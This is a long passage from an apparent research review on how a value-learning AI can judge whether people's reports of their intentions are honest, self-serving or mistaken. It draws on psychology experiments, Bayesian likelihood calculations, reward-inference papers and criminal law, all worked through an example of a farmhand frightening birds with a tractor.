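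In a second pair of scenarios, which had a larger sample, 89% of people said it was permissible for Denise to turn a train towards one person to save five, but only 11% said it was permissible for Frank to shove a man off a bridge for the same purpose. Frank uses the man as a means, touches him, and creates a new danger, whereas Denise only redirects an existing one. Participants could have mentioned any of these differences, yet only 30% of the 330 usable justifications were sufficient. The share was 41% among people who had read some moral philosophy and 27% among the rest.

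### A small difference

Later researchers did not always find that people judge cases like Ned's and Oscar's differently. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, cite one study in which 89% of participants judged the action permissible in both stories and another in which 77% did. They combined 101 published and unpublished studies with a total of 24,058 participants.

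Across these studies, people judged harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect, but the difference was much larger when the means also involved personal contact. When the same people rated both cases on a scale, the standardised difference was 0.71 with contact and 0.24 without it. When different people rated each case, the figures were 0.99 and 0.41. For yes-or-no verdicts without contact, the odds of permitting the harm were 2.18 times as high when it was a side effect. Hauser and colleagues' figures of 56% and 72% give an odds ratio of about 2.0, so their result is typical. Feltz and May think the studies that found no difference probably had too few participants to detect one this small.

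They also consider two explanations for why contact matters so much. Contact may help people notice that somebody is using the victim, which is what they really object to. Or people may object to violence, which usually involves both contact and harm as a means. If the first explanation is right, a learner that infers a rule against harming as a means has described people's values fairly well, although people sometimes fail to see that the rule applies. If the second is right, the rule would forbid a good deal that people do not much mind.

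An average is also a poor guide to any one demonstrator's view. Participants rated Dennis's action 0.50 points more permissible than Evan's on average, but the standard deviation of this difference was 1.68. Many participants must have seen no difference between the two actions, or rated Dennis's as less permissible.

### Moral dumbfounding

The best-known evidence that people cannot explain their moral judgments comes from a different kind of experiment. In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told about 30 American students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged every reason the students gave for condemning this. The share who said it was all right rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. Many of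 the others gave up on finding a reason and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people make moral judgments by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons the interviewer would not let them use. They repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, the disapproving students dropped most of their reasons, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. But when the researchers asked what they believed, none of the 21 could accept that there would be no bad consequences. Most of those who had contradicted themselves explained that they felt under pressure or thought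 they were supposed to assume no harm.

In a further study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted people as dumbfounded only if they believed the story was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when it harms nobody. Only four students who held both beliefs disapproved of Julie and Mark. When an interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, one changed her verdict, one changed her general view, and one said he had only meant to report what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

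McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that the second round of interviews also put pressure on people, so four is a fairer count than one. Their more important objection is that people readily endorse a reason they are offered, which does not show that their judgment rests on it. Mentioning the reason without prompting and applying it consistently to other cases would be better evidence. Few participants met this standard for harm, and the researchers still found people who condemned the siblings and admitted they had no reason.

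Dumbfounding seems to be real but less common than Haidt's interviews suggested. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), the first published replication, participants admitted having no reason in 17% of interview responses, and the rate was 16% to 20% in computer tasks. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, also found it among people in China, India and the Middle East. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes one explanation, which is that people learn that taboo acts are wrong without hearing why discussed.

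The story of Julie and Mark is less of a problem for a learner than that of Evan and Dennis. Cushman and colleagues point out that Haidt asked people to defend a rule, whereas their own experiment tested whether people knew which rule they were following. A student who says "brothers and sisters shouldn't sleep together, and I can't tell you why" has stated his rule, and a learner can apply it. Somebody who forbids Evan's action and permits Dennis's, but cannot say how the two actions differ, has not given the learner a rule.

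### What a learner should ask for

These participants read about strangers and judged what was permissible, so their failures do not show that people cannot report their own aims. The farmhand can say "I was driving off the birds to save the seed" without having any general view about means and side effects, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. The ratings suggest that many people notice whether a harm is a means, since otherwise they could not have judged Evan and Dennis differently. These studies do not show whether people notice it as reliably in their own actions.

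The studies show that asking people to state a rule is a poor way to find out whether their judgments depend on this distinction. A learner should collect verdicts on matched cases and infer the rule from those. For example, it could tell the farmhand about two drivers who each tow a roller across a sown field to save the seed. Both tractors frighten the birds away, and the seed survives. The first driver's roller is too light to bury the seed, so he is relying on the noise to drive off the birds. The second driver's roller buries the seed, so it would have been safe even if the birds had stayed. If the farmhand thinks the first driver acted worse, this is evidence that he objects to frightening birds as a means. Traces of the two drives could not provide this evidence, because they leave out what each driver was relying on.

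The experiments also suggest how to present such cases. The learner should present the two drivers' cases some time apart, because people who read Ned's and Oscar's stories together hardly ever distinguished them. A seven-point scale can register a slight difference that a yes-or-no question would miss. Because individual ratings vary so much, the learner needs several pairs about different harms before it attributes a rule to one person. The two cases in each pair should differ in only one respect, because a learner that had only Denise's and Frank's cases could not tell whether the demonstrator objected to using the man or to touching him.

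Hauser and colleagues stress that they studied what people think permissible, not how they behave, so the farmhand may not keep to the rule he applies to others. He may also reject the rule once he sees it written down, as some participants did with physical contact. The learner can find this out by showing him the inferred rule and the verdicts that led to it, and asking whether he wants it followed. His refusal would be a good reason not to act on the rule, but his agreement would not prove that the rule had produced his verdicts, since people readily endorse a reason they are offered.

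## When are answers self-serving or wrong because the case is imagined?

Suppose the farmhand drove at the birds to save the seed. His employer, who is fond of birds, asks whether he would have taken a quiet tractor if there had been one. He says yes, although in fact he would have refused it. He may be lying to escape blame. He may have persuaded himself that he is not the sort of man who chases birds. Or he may be honestly trying to picture a morning with a quiet tractor, and getting himself wrong. (People also give false reasons without any motive, as they did with the swapped photographs.)

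The employer hears the same "yes" each time, but the errors should respond differently to a change in how she asks.

| Change | Lying to avoid blame | Protecting a good self-image | Misjudging an imagined case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can link the answer to him | Error shrinks | Error stays | Error stays |
| He predicts other people, not himself | Error shrinks | Error shrinks | Error stays |
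| He goes through the case in detail | Error stays | Error stays | Error shrinks |

The direction of the error is another clue. People who lie or deceive themselves should err in the direction that flatters them, while people who misjudge an imagined case could err in either direction. These are only expectations. For instance, a detailed description of the case might also make it harder for people to deceive themselves.

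### Why "it was only a side effect" is an attractive excuse

People on average judge harm more severely when it is a means than when it is a side effect, so someone who has caused harm can hope for less blame by calling it a side effect. The recorded drive is consistent with that claim, and the driver can usually name some respectable effect as his aim. The man who was saving the seed did reach the gate sooner by crossing the field, so he only has to say he crossed for that reason.

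The excuse that a harm was only foreseen works less well when people blame foreseen harm too. Most of Knobe's participants said that the indifferent chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. A demonstrator therefore has a reason to add that he regretted the harm. In the earlier table of answers, the regretted side effect is the answer that makes him look most considerate of the birds.

The answer that flatters a demonstrator depends on who is listening. If the employer wants birds kept off the crop, the man who was only in a hurry has a reason to say that he was guarding the seed. When people admire a side effect of what he did, a demonstrator is tempted to present it as his aim.

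People also seem to tell half-truths more easily than plain lies. In 2011 the psychologist Shaul Shalvi and colleagues had people roll a die in private and report the first roll, which determined their pay. Those who could roll again afterwards, supposedly to check the die, inflated their reports more than people who rolled only once, and their numbers looked much like the best of several rolls. They had at least seen the number they reported. A farmhand who thought about both the time and the seed before he turned into the field can likewise report the better-looking reason.

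### Choosing not to know

Some people prepare an excuse before they act. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had people choose between $6 for themselves (option A) and $5 (option B). Their choice also determined what a stranger received. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that when choosers knew the stranger would get $1 under A and $5 under B, 74% gave up a dollar and took B.

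In another version, there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which would make A better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out, for free. 44% did not click, and 86% of those took A. Of the people who clicked and learned that A would leave the stranger with $1, only 25% took it.

This result has held up on average. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that 45% of 3,332 participants across 14 published studies of the game stayed ignorant, with shares ranging from 16% to 73% between studies. *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) of 6,531 participants in this and similar games, found that 40% avoided the information and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people were given the information.

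It is less clear whether they are trying to fool others or themselves. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the original result in a double-blind experiment, designed to stop even the experimenters from linking choices to individuals. Fear of other people's opinion is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and Vu and colleagues found evidence consistent with people wanting to think well of themselves. But ignorance can also protect a reputation, since Grossman and Hua cite an experiment in which others blamed people less if they had been ignorant.

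Some participants may not have thought much about the button. In one study, far fewer stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to look. But inattention doesn't easily explain why people readily looked when ignorance would not have excused a selfish choice. Spiekermann mentions another possibility, that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help, and so aren't deceiving anyone.

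A farmhand who suspects that larks are nesting in the field can likewise avoid looking. If he then crushes a nest, he can truthfully say that he didn't know it was there. He neither aimed at the harm nor quite foresaw it, so questions about ends, means and side effects won't reveal that he avoided looking. The learner would have to ask whether he could have checked, and why he didn't.

### Fooling others and fooling oneself

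Spiekermann also describes two experiments that come closer to separating lies from self-deception. Ockenfels and Werner had 701 members of the public divide money with a stranger through a German newspaper's website. The pot was either €1,000 or €3,000, and participants said what they would give in each case. When the stranger would learn the size of the pot, 2.6% gave exactly €500 out of €3,000. When the stranger would not, 7.6% did. Since €500 is half of €1,000, some of these people were apparently pretending to share the smaller pot equally. They knew the pot's real size, so they were misleading the stranger rather than themselves.

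Konow looked for people who had misled themselves. Participants each stuffed ten envelopes, and the experimenter arbitrarily credited one member of every pair with more money per envelope. The member with more credit divided the pair's earnings and kept 59% on average. To distinguish self-deception from ordinary selfishness, Konow then had the same people divide the earnings of two strangers with the same unequal credits, where they had nothing to gain. They again favoured the one with more credit, while people who had not first divided money for themselves split the strangers' earnings equally. After leaving out choices that did not fit the theory, Konow found this bias in 39% of the dividers. Spiekermann concedes that these dividers may just have sided with the stranger who resembled them.

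If it was self-deception, a demonstrator's moral judgments can change to suit something he has already done. A learner that wants the farmhand's views on frightening birds should therefore ask for them before asking about his own drive.

### Predicting oneself

People also mispredict their own behavior when they have little to hide. Epley and Dunning (2000) asked American students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale. 83% said that they would, and they thought that 56% of their fellow students would, but only 43% did. They overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and their fellow students by 13. By the test in the table, most of their error about themselves looks like self-flattery. It might also come from knowing their own good intentions but not other people's.

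People also sometimes predict that they will behave worse than they do. In 2011 Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould gave one group of students a maths test on which they could cheat, and asked another group to predict how much they would cheat. The predictors expected more cheating than took place, an error that a wish to look good would not produce. One explanation is emotional. Imagining an event usually produces a weaker bodily response than living through it, according to The Jury Expert (2012), a journal for trial consultants. A student who pictures the test may therefore not feel the nervousness that would stop her from cheating.

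Economists have measured the same kind of error in money and call it hypothetical bias. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they did pay. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, though a few were far higher. Stated payments were therefore typically somewhat inflated, but still related to the real ones.

### Money against somebody's pain

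The gap can be much wider when the selfish choice hurts someone. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 participants £20 and introduced them to another volunteer. In each of 20 rounds, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken or cancel a painful electric shock to the volunteer, whose hand they watched on a screen. A draw at the end could multiply the money they kept by up to ten. The volunteer was working with the researchers, and the video was prerecorded. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do.

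The readers said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. The people with real money kept £12.52, and all of them kept something. The standardised difference is very large, at 2.05.

Some of the difference between the two groups probably comes from how the researchers asked. People playing with real money could compromise in every round, while the readers had to say whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of the readers' answers are exactly what would result if two of the 26 had kept everything and the other 24 nothing. The two groups also believed they were in different kinds of study, because the researchers had advertised the real version as an experiment on economic decisions.

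FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imagined version more realistic in three steps. One group read a longer description. Another went through all 20 rounds with imaginary money. A third also met the volunteer and felt a sample shock, so that only the money and the volunteer's shocks were imaginary. The amount people kept rose at every step, and the third group kept almost the same amount as the people with real money.

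This suggests that the first readers were mostly not lying. People in the third group could have claimed to be generous without giving up any money, and they had just met the person they were imagining hurting, yet they admitted that they would keep the money. In a survey of 88 other people, 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real. This also points to honest error, because the respondents were predicting what strangers would do and had no image of their own to protect.

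### Shocks to mice

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version of the trolley problem in a laboratory. Students saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button that sent it to the single mouse. The machine did not actually shock any mice. Of the 192 students who stood in front of the cages, 16% did not press the button. Of the 83 who only read about the cages, 34% said they would not press it. The odds of doing nothing were about 2.7 times as high in the imagined case.

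Students who pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards. Bostyn suggested to Medical Xpress, in *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), that people answering an imaginary question can choose the most socially acceptable answer because they do not have to live with the result. The paper also offers an innocent explanation, that people misjudge such situations because they have no experience of them.

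The students had earlier rated ten imaginary dilemmas. Those more willing to sacrifice one person for several were more likely to say they would press the button for imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14. For the real mice, the ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. Evans and Brandt found no significant difference between the two ratios, so these results don't establish that imaginary dilemmas predict only other imaginary answers. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this and say that their sample was too small for the comparison. The students with imaginary mice had also just finished the ten dilemmas, so some may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers.

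Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, doubt that the students believed in the shocks. On average, the students were 55% certain that there would be none. Leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results, but choosing between shocks that might not happen is not quite the same as facing the real dilemma.

Their other objection matters more to a learner. In an earlier experiment, they let participants click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, would lose a meal.

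| | Said they would intervene | Intervened when it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Mice and shocks | 66% | 84% |
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

People intervened more often with the mice than the imagined answers suggested, and less often with the meals. Bostyn and Roets point out that the meals were a gift the children would not have had without the experiment, and that the children were on another continent. These differences may well explain the reversal. But a learner that has only a demonstrator's imagined answer cannot correct it by a fixed amount, because the error may be in either direction.

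Colman and colleagues also describe a version in which participants had to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, so that the loss of that child's meal was the means of saving the others. Fewer people judged this permissible than judged the switch permissible, but the number who did it was not significantly different. This doesn't prove that people were equally willing to do both, but it suggests that someone who condemns using harm as a means may still do it themselves.

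### When imagined answers predict real ones

Bostyn's group later ran a trolley problem with human victims and, this time, real shocks. In the two studies in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants could let two people receive painful shocks or have a third person receive one instead. According to the paper, participants' answers to traditional imaginary dilemmas predicted their real choices moderately well, but Bostyn calls the connection "very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

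After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Bostyn reports that a participant's first choice did not help predict the second. A real choice can therefore be a poor predictor of the next one, and it would be unfair to expect an imagined choice to do better. A demonstrator's answer may have been correct about the earlier occasion even if it does not match his later behaviour.

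Imagined answers can also stay informative for years. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) retested 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems four to five years earlier. This time the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had once let a larger group die by doing nothing were more likely to let the larger number of bonuses be destroyed. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss of life were more likely to minimise the lost bonuses. The old answers were worse at predicting who would pull the lever when doing so caused equal or greater damage. A dollar is a small stake, so the study is weak evidence about choices where someone stands to lose a lot.

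None of these participants had ever stood beside a runaway trolley, but the farmhand has driven across fields for years and needs to imagine only one change to a familiar morning. If inexperience causes much of the error, he should predict his own behavior better than they did, although none of these studies tested this.

### "Would you have avoided the harm if you could?"

Naming the goal and offering a specific alternative, such as the quiet tractor, makes this question less ambiguous, but the answers are still prone to all the errors described here.

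The demonstrator can say yes without giving up the seed or waiting while somebody fetches the other tractor. No one can observe the morning he describes, so no one will find out if his answer is false. If he is protecting his self-image, he can even believe it himself. If he is honest, he may still picture the frightened birds more clearly than the seed disappearing, just as the readers of the short description seem to have given more weight to another person's pain than to £20 that they did not have. When almost every demonstrator says yes, whatever his motive was, a yes is weak evidence of regret.

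The wording can make this worse, because the farmhand can tell from "harm" and "avoided" which answer is the decent one. Vu, the first author of *Ignorance by Choice*, argues that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and so encourages them to avoid information, and suggests testing whether a lighter moral emphasis helps. The same may be true of questions about past conduct. Asking "Which tractor would you have taken?" makes the decent answer less obvious.

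The £20 experiment also suggests giving him more detail to imagine. The learner could remind him what time it was, where the birds were feeding and what he had to do at the gate. It could then describe both tractors and let him go through the morning one decision at a time, including what he would have done about the birds still on the seed. If he pictures them eating, he may realise that he would have refused the quiet tractor after all. The extra detail helps only if he was mistaken, since if he was lying he can use it to support the lie.

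## How much should a learner trust an answer, and how can it check one?

An honest driver and a lying one can both say they never meant to frighten the birds. A likelihood ratio measures how strong this answer is as evidence by comparing how often each kind of driver gives it.

### The weight of one answer

Suppose the learner has watched the farmhand cross the field. It gives a probability of 0.7 to the birds' flight being a side effect, and 0.3 to his having aimed at it, whether as an end or a means. It then asks him which it was. Suppose that 95% of drivers for whom it was a side effect say so, and the rest misunderstand the question or misremember. Of the drivers who aimed at it, 80% also say "side effect", because admitting the aim would bring blame. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a side effect after this answer is

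0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80) = 0.665 / 0.905 ≈ 0.735

An admission is stronger evidence. Drivers who aimed at the flight admit it 20% of the time, and the others say by mistake that they did 5% of the time. An admission is therefore four times as likely from a driver who aimed at the flight, and it raises the probability that the driver did so from 0.30 to about 0.63. The probability rises no further because most drivers did not aim at the flight. Out of 100 drivers, on average, 6 of the 30 who aimed at it admit it, and 3.5 of the other 70 say by mistake that they did.

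Now suppose that the truth would cost the farmhand nothing, and that 90% of drivers who aimed at the flight then admit it.

| Answer | Ratio in favour of a side effect | Probability of a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.70 |
| "Side effect", blame expected | 1.19 | 0.735 |
| "I meant to", blame expected | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| "Side effect", no blame | 9.5 | 0.96 |
| "I meant to", no blame | 0.06 | 0.11 |

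The expected information gain from the question is 0.04 bits if drivers expect blame and 0.55 bits if they don't.

These percentages are invented, and a learner would need real ones. It cannot get them from the farmhand's answers alone, because somebody has to know independently which answers were false. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, recruited 6,505 people online and paid a $2 bonus to those who reported winning a dice game, then asked them whether they had reported honestly. In one of the two games the computer had recorded every roll, so the researchers could count the cheats who denied cheating and the honest players who confessed to it. A learner asking about motives would have no such record to check the answers against.

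### Words and drives in one calculation

A learner that hears answers and also watches drives needs to weigh them on the same scale. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a formal setting for this. They treat demonstrations, comparisons, instructions and even switching a robot off as choices that reveal a reward function. The learner has to specify the options the person was choosing among, and which robot behaviour each option stands for. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have left it alone, so he must have thought it better for the robot to stop where it was than to finish its path. They assume noisy rationality, so the probability of choosing option c is proportional to

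exp(β × r(c))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

With language, the options are the things the person might have said, and comparing them helps to show what the person meant. A robot that never moved would obey "Do not go into the water", but somebody who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

The formula assumes that the farmhand chooses his words only for their effect on the robot. Someone who expects blame also considers their effect on himself, and the learner can add that effect to the exponent. With β at 1, 90% candour means that the truth is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to the farmhand than a denial. When he expects blame and candour falls to 20%, the truth is worth ln 4, or about 1.4, less than a denial. Expecting blame therefore lowers the value of the truth relative to a denial by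 about 3.6, on the same scale where the field was 2 better than the road.

Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the signals if the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. Suppose the farmhand says "side effect" and later crosses the field on a morning without birds. An indifferent man in a hurry would cross with probability 0.88, and a man who had aimed at the birds would cross with probability 0.12, so the crossing favours a side effect by a factor of 7.4. The answer and the crossing together raise the probability of a side effect from 0.70 to 0.953, while the crossing alone would have raised it to 0.945. If he takes the road instead, the probability falls to 0.27 despite his answer.

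The drive is not always independent of the answer it is meant to check. A man who has just claimed to be in a hurry may cross the empty field to make his story look true, which makes the drive weaker evidence for that story.

### If the learner assumes honesty

Suppose the farmhand expects blame, but the learner uses the figures for drivers who do not. When he says "side effect", the learner gives that explanation a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.735. This leaves a 4% chance that he aimed at the birds, when the correct figure is about 27%. A learner that assumes nobody ever lies or makes a mistake does even worse, because it gives the aim he denies a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise.

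A learner that allows for excuses gains little from the answer but is not misled by it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar contrast in simulations of irrational people. Irrationality did far more damage when the learner treated every kind as ordinary noise than when it knew the type. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one lies beyond the distance he considers. A learner that thinks he considered both will conclude that the small one is worth nearly as much to him as the larger one.

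How much harm a slightly wrong model does is the subject of Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Their proof gives the person a peculiar bias at exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe, which they think unlikely in practice. With a further assumption, they prove that

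expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's, and c is a constant that comes from the assumption. They also collected play from 10 people in a game about landing a spacecraft, most of whom misjudged gravity, and found that the inferred reward improved steadily as the model of the players did.

This is encouraging for ordinary clumsiness, but excuses may break the assumption, which is roughly that if an answer becomes less likely as a desire grows, it does not become more likely again as the desire grows further. A man with a mild wish to be rid of the birds may deny it less often than a man with no such wish, while a man who hates them may be ashamed and deny it more often. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data are enough to identify one reward function, and the tractor's trace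 is not.

The learner can also be wrong about what the person could have said. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, a learner with the wrong set of options updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. If the farmhand merely relied on the birds leaving but has to tick either "aim" or "side effect", neither box is correct. A learner that does not know this will take his answer at face value.

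### Asking again

Suppose the learner asks the same question five times and hears "side effect" every time. If the answers were independent, the ratio would be 1.19 to the fifth power, about 2.4, and the probability would reach 0.85. But a driver who has decided to deny something will usually keep denying it. If every driver simply repeats himself, the last four answers add nothing and the probability stays at 0.735. If drivers repeat themselves 80% of the time and otherwise answer independently, a second denial raises it only to 0.741. A learner that wrongly assumed the answers were both candid and independent would be at 0.995 after two denials.

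Rewording a question helps only if it addresses the reason for the error. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, asked 133 people at a conference of behavioural researchers about 25 dubious practices. It made no difference whether the question said "Falsifying data" or "I have falsified data". But people who could answer "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to an average of 6.0 practices, compared with 3.8 for those who had to say yes or no. Apparently some people who had engaged in a practice once or twice answered "no" when they had only those two options. The farmhand might likewise deny that he was driving off the birds but agree that getting rid of them mattered a little.

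Asking several hypothetical questions also makes a false story harder to keep up. To be consistent, a seed-saver who claims he was only in a hurry has to say that he would have crossed if the birds were going to stay, would have refused the netting, and would have left the horn alone. An inconsistent answer is evidence against him, although honest people make mistakes too. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, since a careful liar can work them out and a man who believes his own excuse will give them sincerely.

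### A series of decisions

Later behaviour is a better check when the demonstrator has to make the choice again each time. Kamm describes how a series of military decisions could reveal an intention to destroy an ethnic group. Planners repeatedly drop operations that are unlikely to destroy part of the group in favour of ones that are likely to, though these are no more effective militarily. The state can truthfully say that every operation had a military purpose, but that doesn't explain the pattern of choices.

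If two targets are equally useful and the planners are indifferent to the harm, they should pick the more harmful one about half the time, so the probability of picking it six times out of six is 1 in 64. If planners who wanted the harm would pick it every time, those six choices are 64 times as likely from them as from indifferent planners. The corresponding ratio for six copied denials would still be 1.19.

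The figure of 64 depends on the targets being equal. If the harmful target was closer to the airfield on all six occasions, distance would explain the whole series. Kamm adds that another bad motive can obscure the intention. Militarily useless bombing is not clear proof of an aim to destroy the group if it prolonged the war and kept a leader in power, because that may have been the motive.

For the farmhand, the equivalent is a series of mornings with two equally quick routes to the gate, one of which disturbs birds. If he regularly took that route, it would be strong evidence that he meant to disturb them, provided his goals stayed the same throughout.

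### Answers given beforehand, and records

People can revise their stated intentions to fit what happened. In the main survey by John and colleagues, 27% of psychologists who had no special incentive to be honest admitted to reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it from the start. A statement made before the result would have exposed this. Similarly, the learner can ask the farmhand before he sets off what he is going to do and what would make the drive a failure.

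He has less to excuse at that point, though he may expect a complaint. The question could also change how he drives by making him think about the birds. Asking then is a good check against faulty memory and later rationalisation, but a weaker one against a demonstrator who plans to deceive.

A record of deliberations has the same advantage without the interruption. Kamm imagines minutes in which somebody objects to an operation because it has little chance of destroying the ethnic group. Others reply with weightier reasons to go ahead, and add that there is still some chance of destroying it. The operation goes ahead. The minutes show that the possible destruction counted in its favour, which can't be seen from the choice alone. The effect-absent question would miss this aim, because the planners would have acted even with no chance of destroying the group.

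The farmhand may have left a similar record, such as a radio message that he was late and that the birds were at the seed again. But people who expect an inquiry may write their minutes with it in mind, so if they leave out a reason, that is poor evidence that they didn't have it. People also don't always act on the reasons they mention, which was Davidson's point about reasons and causes.

### Taking away the blame

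In the opening calculation, removing blame made the same answer eight times as strong, but this is harder to achieve in practice. Höglinger and Jann describe a study by Kreuter and colleagues that compared what university graduates said about their poor marks with the university's records. False denials were most common in telephone interviews, but they were still common when graduates answered online without an interviewer.

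Survey researchers have also tried to protect people by adding chance to their answers. In one version, the respondent tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says "yes" regardless if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that he has anything to admit. Because researchers know how often coins land tails, they can still estimate the share of a large group whose true answer is "yes".

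The protection also makes any one person's answer less informative. Suppose the learner asks the farmhand whether he aimed at the birds, and he follows the instructions exactly. He says "yes" with probability 1 if he did and 0.5 if he did not, so a "yes" raises the probability that he aimed at them only from 0.30 to 0.46. An ordinary admission under threat of blame raised it to 0.63.

The coin doesn't reliably produce candour either. Höglinger and Jann found that this method and a close relative did not reduce misreporting about the dice. A third method asks only whether the true answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same or different. It reduced false denials but increased false confessions, and overall none of the three did better than asking directly. (An earlier meta-analysis, of studies up to 2000, had found such methods more accurate on average, with very variable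 results.)

For a single demonstrator, a believable promise not to punish him seems more useful. The learner usually can't make that promise, so it has to come from whoever could blame him. On the farm, that is his employer.

### What other people can add

An onlooker can also be asked, and has no reason to make excuses. Suppose a neighbour identifies drivers' motives correctly 60% of the time, whatever the motive. His judgement that the birds were a side effect has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which makes it stronger evidence than the farmhand's own denial when the farmhand expects blame. If their errors are independent, the two answers together raise the probability that the birds were a side effect from 0.70 to 0.81. When the farmhand expects no blame, his own answer is the stronger evidence, and in experiments by Morris and colleagues, people described their own choices better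 than observers could.

All four accounts of the farmhand predict the same drive, so the neighbour has to know something beyond it. For example, he might have heard the farmhand complaining about the birds the night before. If he has only heard the farmhand's own explanation, he adds no new evidence.

John and colleagues used outside judgements to correct a whole profession's answers. Psychologists admitted or denied each practice, and also estimated what share of their colleagues had engaged in it and what share of those would admit it. Dividing the admission rate by the second estimate gives another figure for how common the practice is. With an incentive for honesty, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, but combining the admission rate, the psychologists' estimate of how common the practice was, and the calculated figure gave 9%.

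Dividing by the admission rate can overestimate misconduct, as the tractor example shows. Of the drivers who expect blame, 9.5% say they aimed at the birds, and only 20% of those who actually aimed at them admit it. Dividing 9.5% by 0.2 gives 47.5%, but the true share is 30%. The excess comes entirely from innocent drivers who said "I meant to" by mistake, so even a few false confessions can make rare misconduct look common.

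### How criminal courts infer intention

Courts often have to decide what someone intended when he denies it. One English trial judge told a jury that it could not "take the top of a man's head off" and had to judge his intention from what he did, what he said and all the circumstances. Duff traces such remarks to dualism, the doctrine that minds are private and separate from bodies, so that other people can only infer what goes on in them.

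English judges used to rely heavily on a presumption that a person intends the natural and probable results of his acts. Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a jury need not infer intent merely because a result was natural and probable, and must consider all the evidence. The presumption makes some sense for foresight, because if any normal person would have seen a result coming, it is reasonable to ask the defendant why he didn't. But this helps a jury establish only foresight, which every one of the farmhands had.

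Two cases from the 1980s that Duff discusses show how the further step works. Mr Moloney shot his stepfather dead from about six feet away during a drunken contest over who could load a shotgun faster. He said it was a lark and he had never thought it might hurt anyone. The House of Lords thought that if he had realised where the gun was pointing, the inference that he intended to kill would be inescapable. In the other case, striking miners pushed concrete from a bridge and killed a man who was driving one of their colleagues to work. They said they had meant to drop it in the middle lane, away from the car, to frighten the two men. One judge summed up the prosecution's case by asking what someone who threw such things could have intended if not serious injury.

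This amounts to asking for a rival hypothesis and judging how well it explains the conduct. Details such as the range and the lane matter because they are likely under one hypothesis and unlikely under the other. The method works best when every innocent explanation is far-fetched. In the tractor case, "What else could he have intended?" is easy to answer, because he could have intended to reach the gate. A court would then have to acquit him of aiming at the birds or rely on what he foresaw, whereas a learner can keep its estimate of 0.735 and keep looking for evidence.

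### Paying for the truth

Economists have designed payments that make honesty the most profitable answer even when nobody can check it. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer. An answer then earns

log (share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted)

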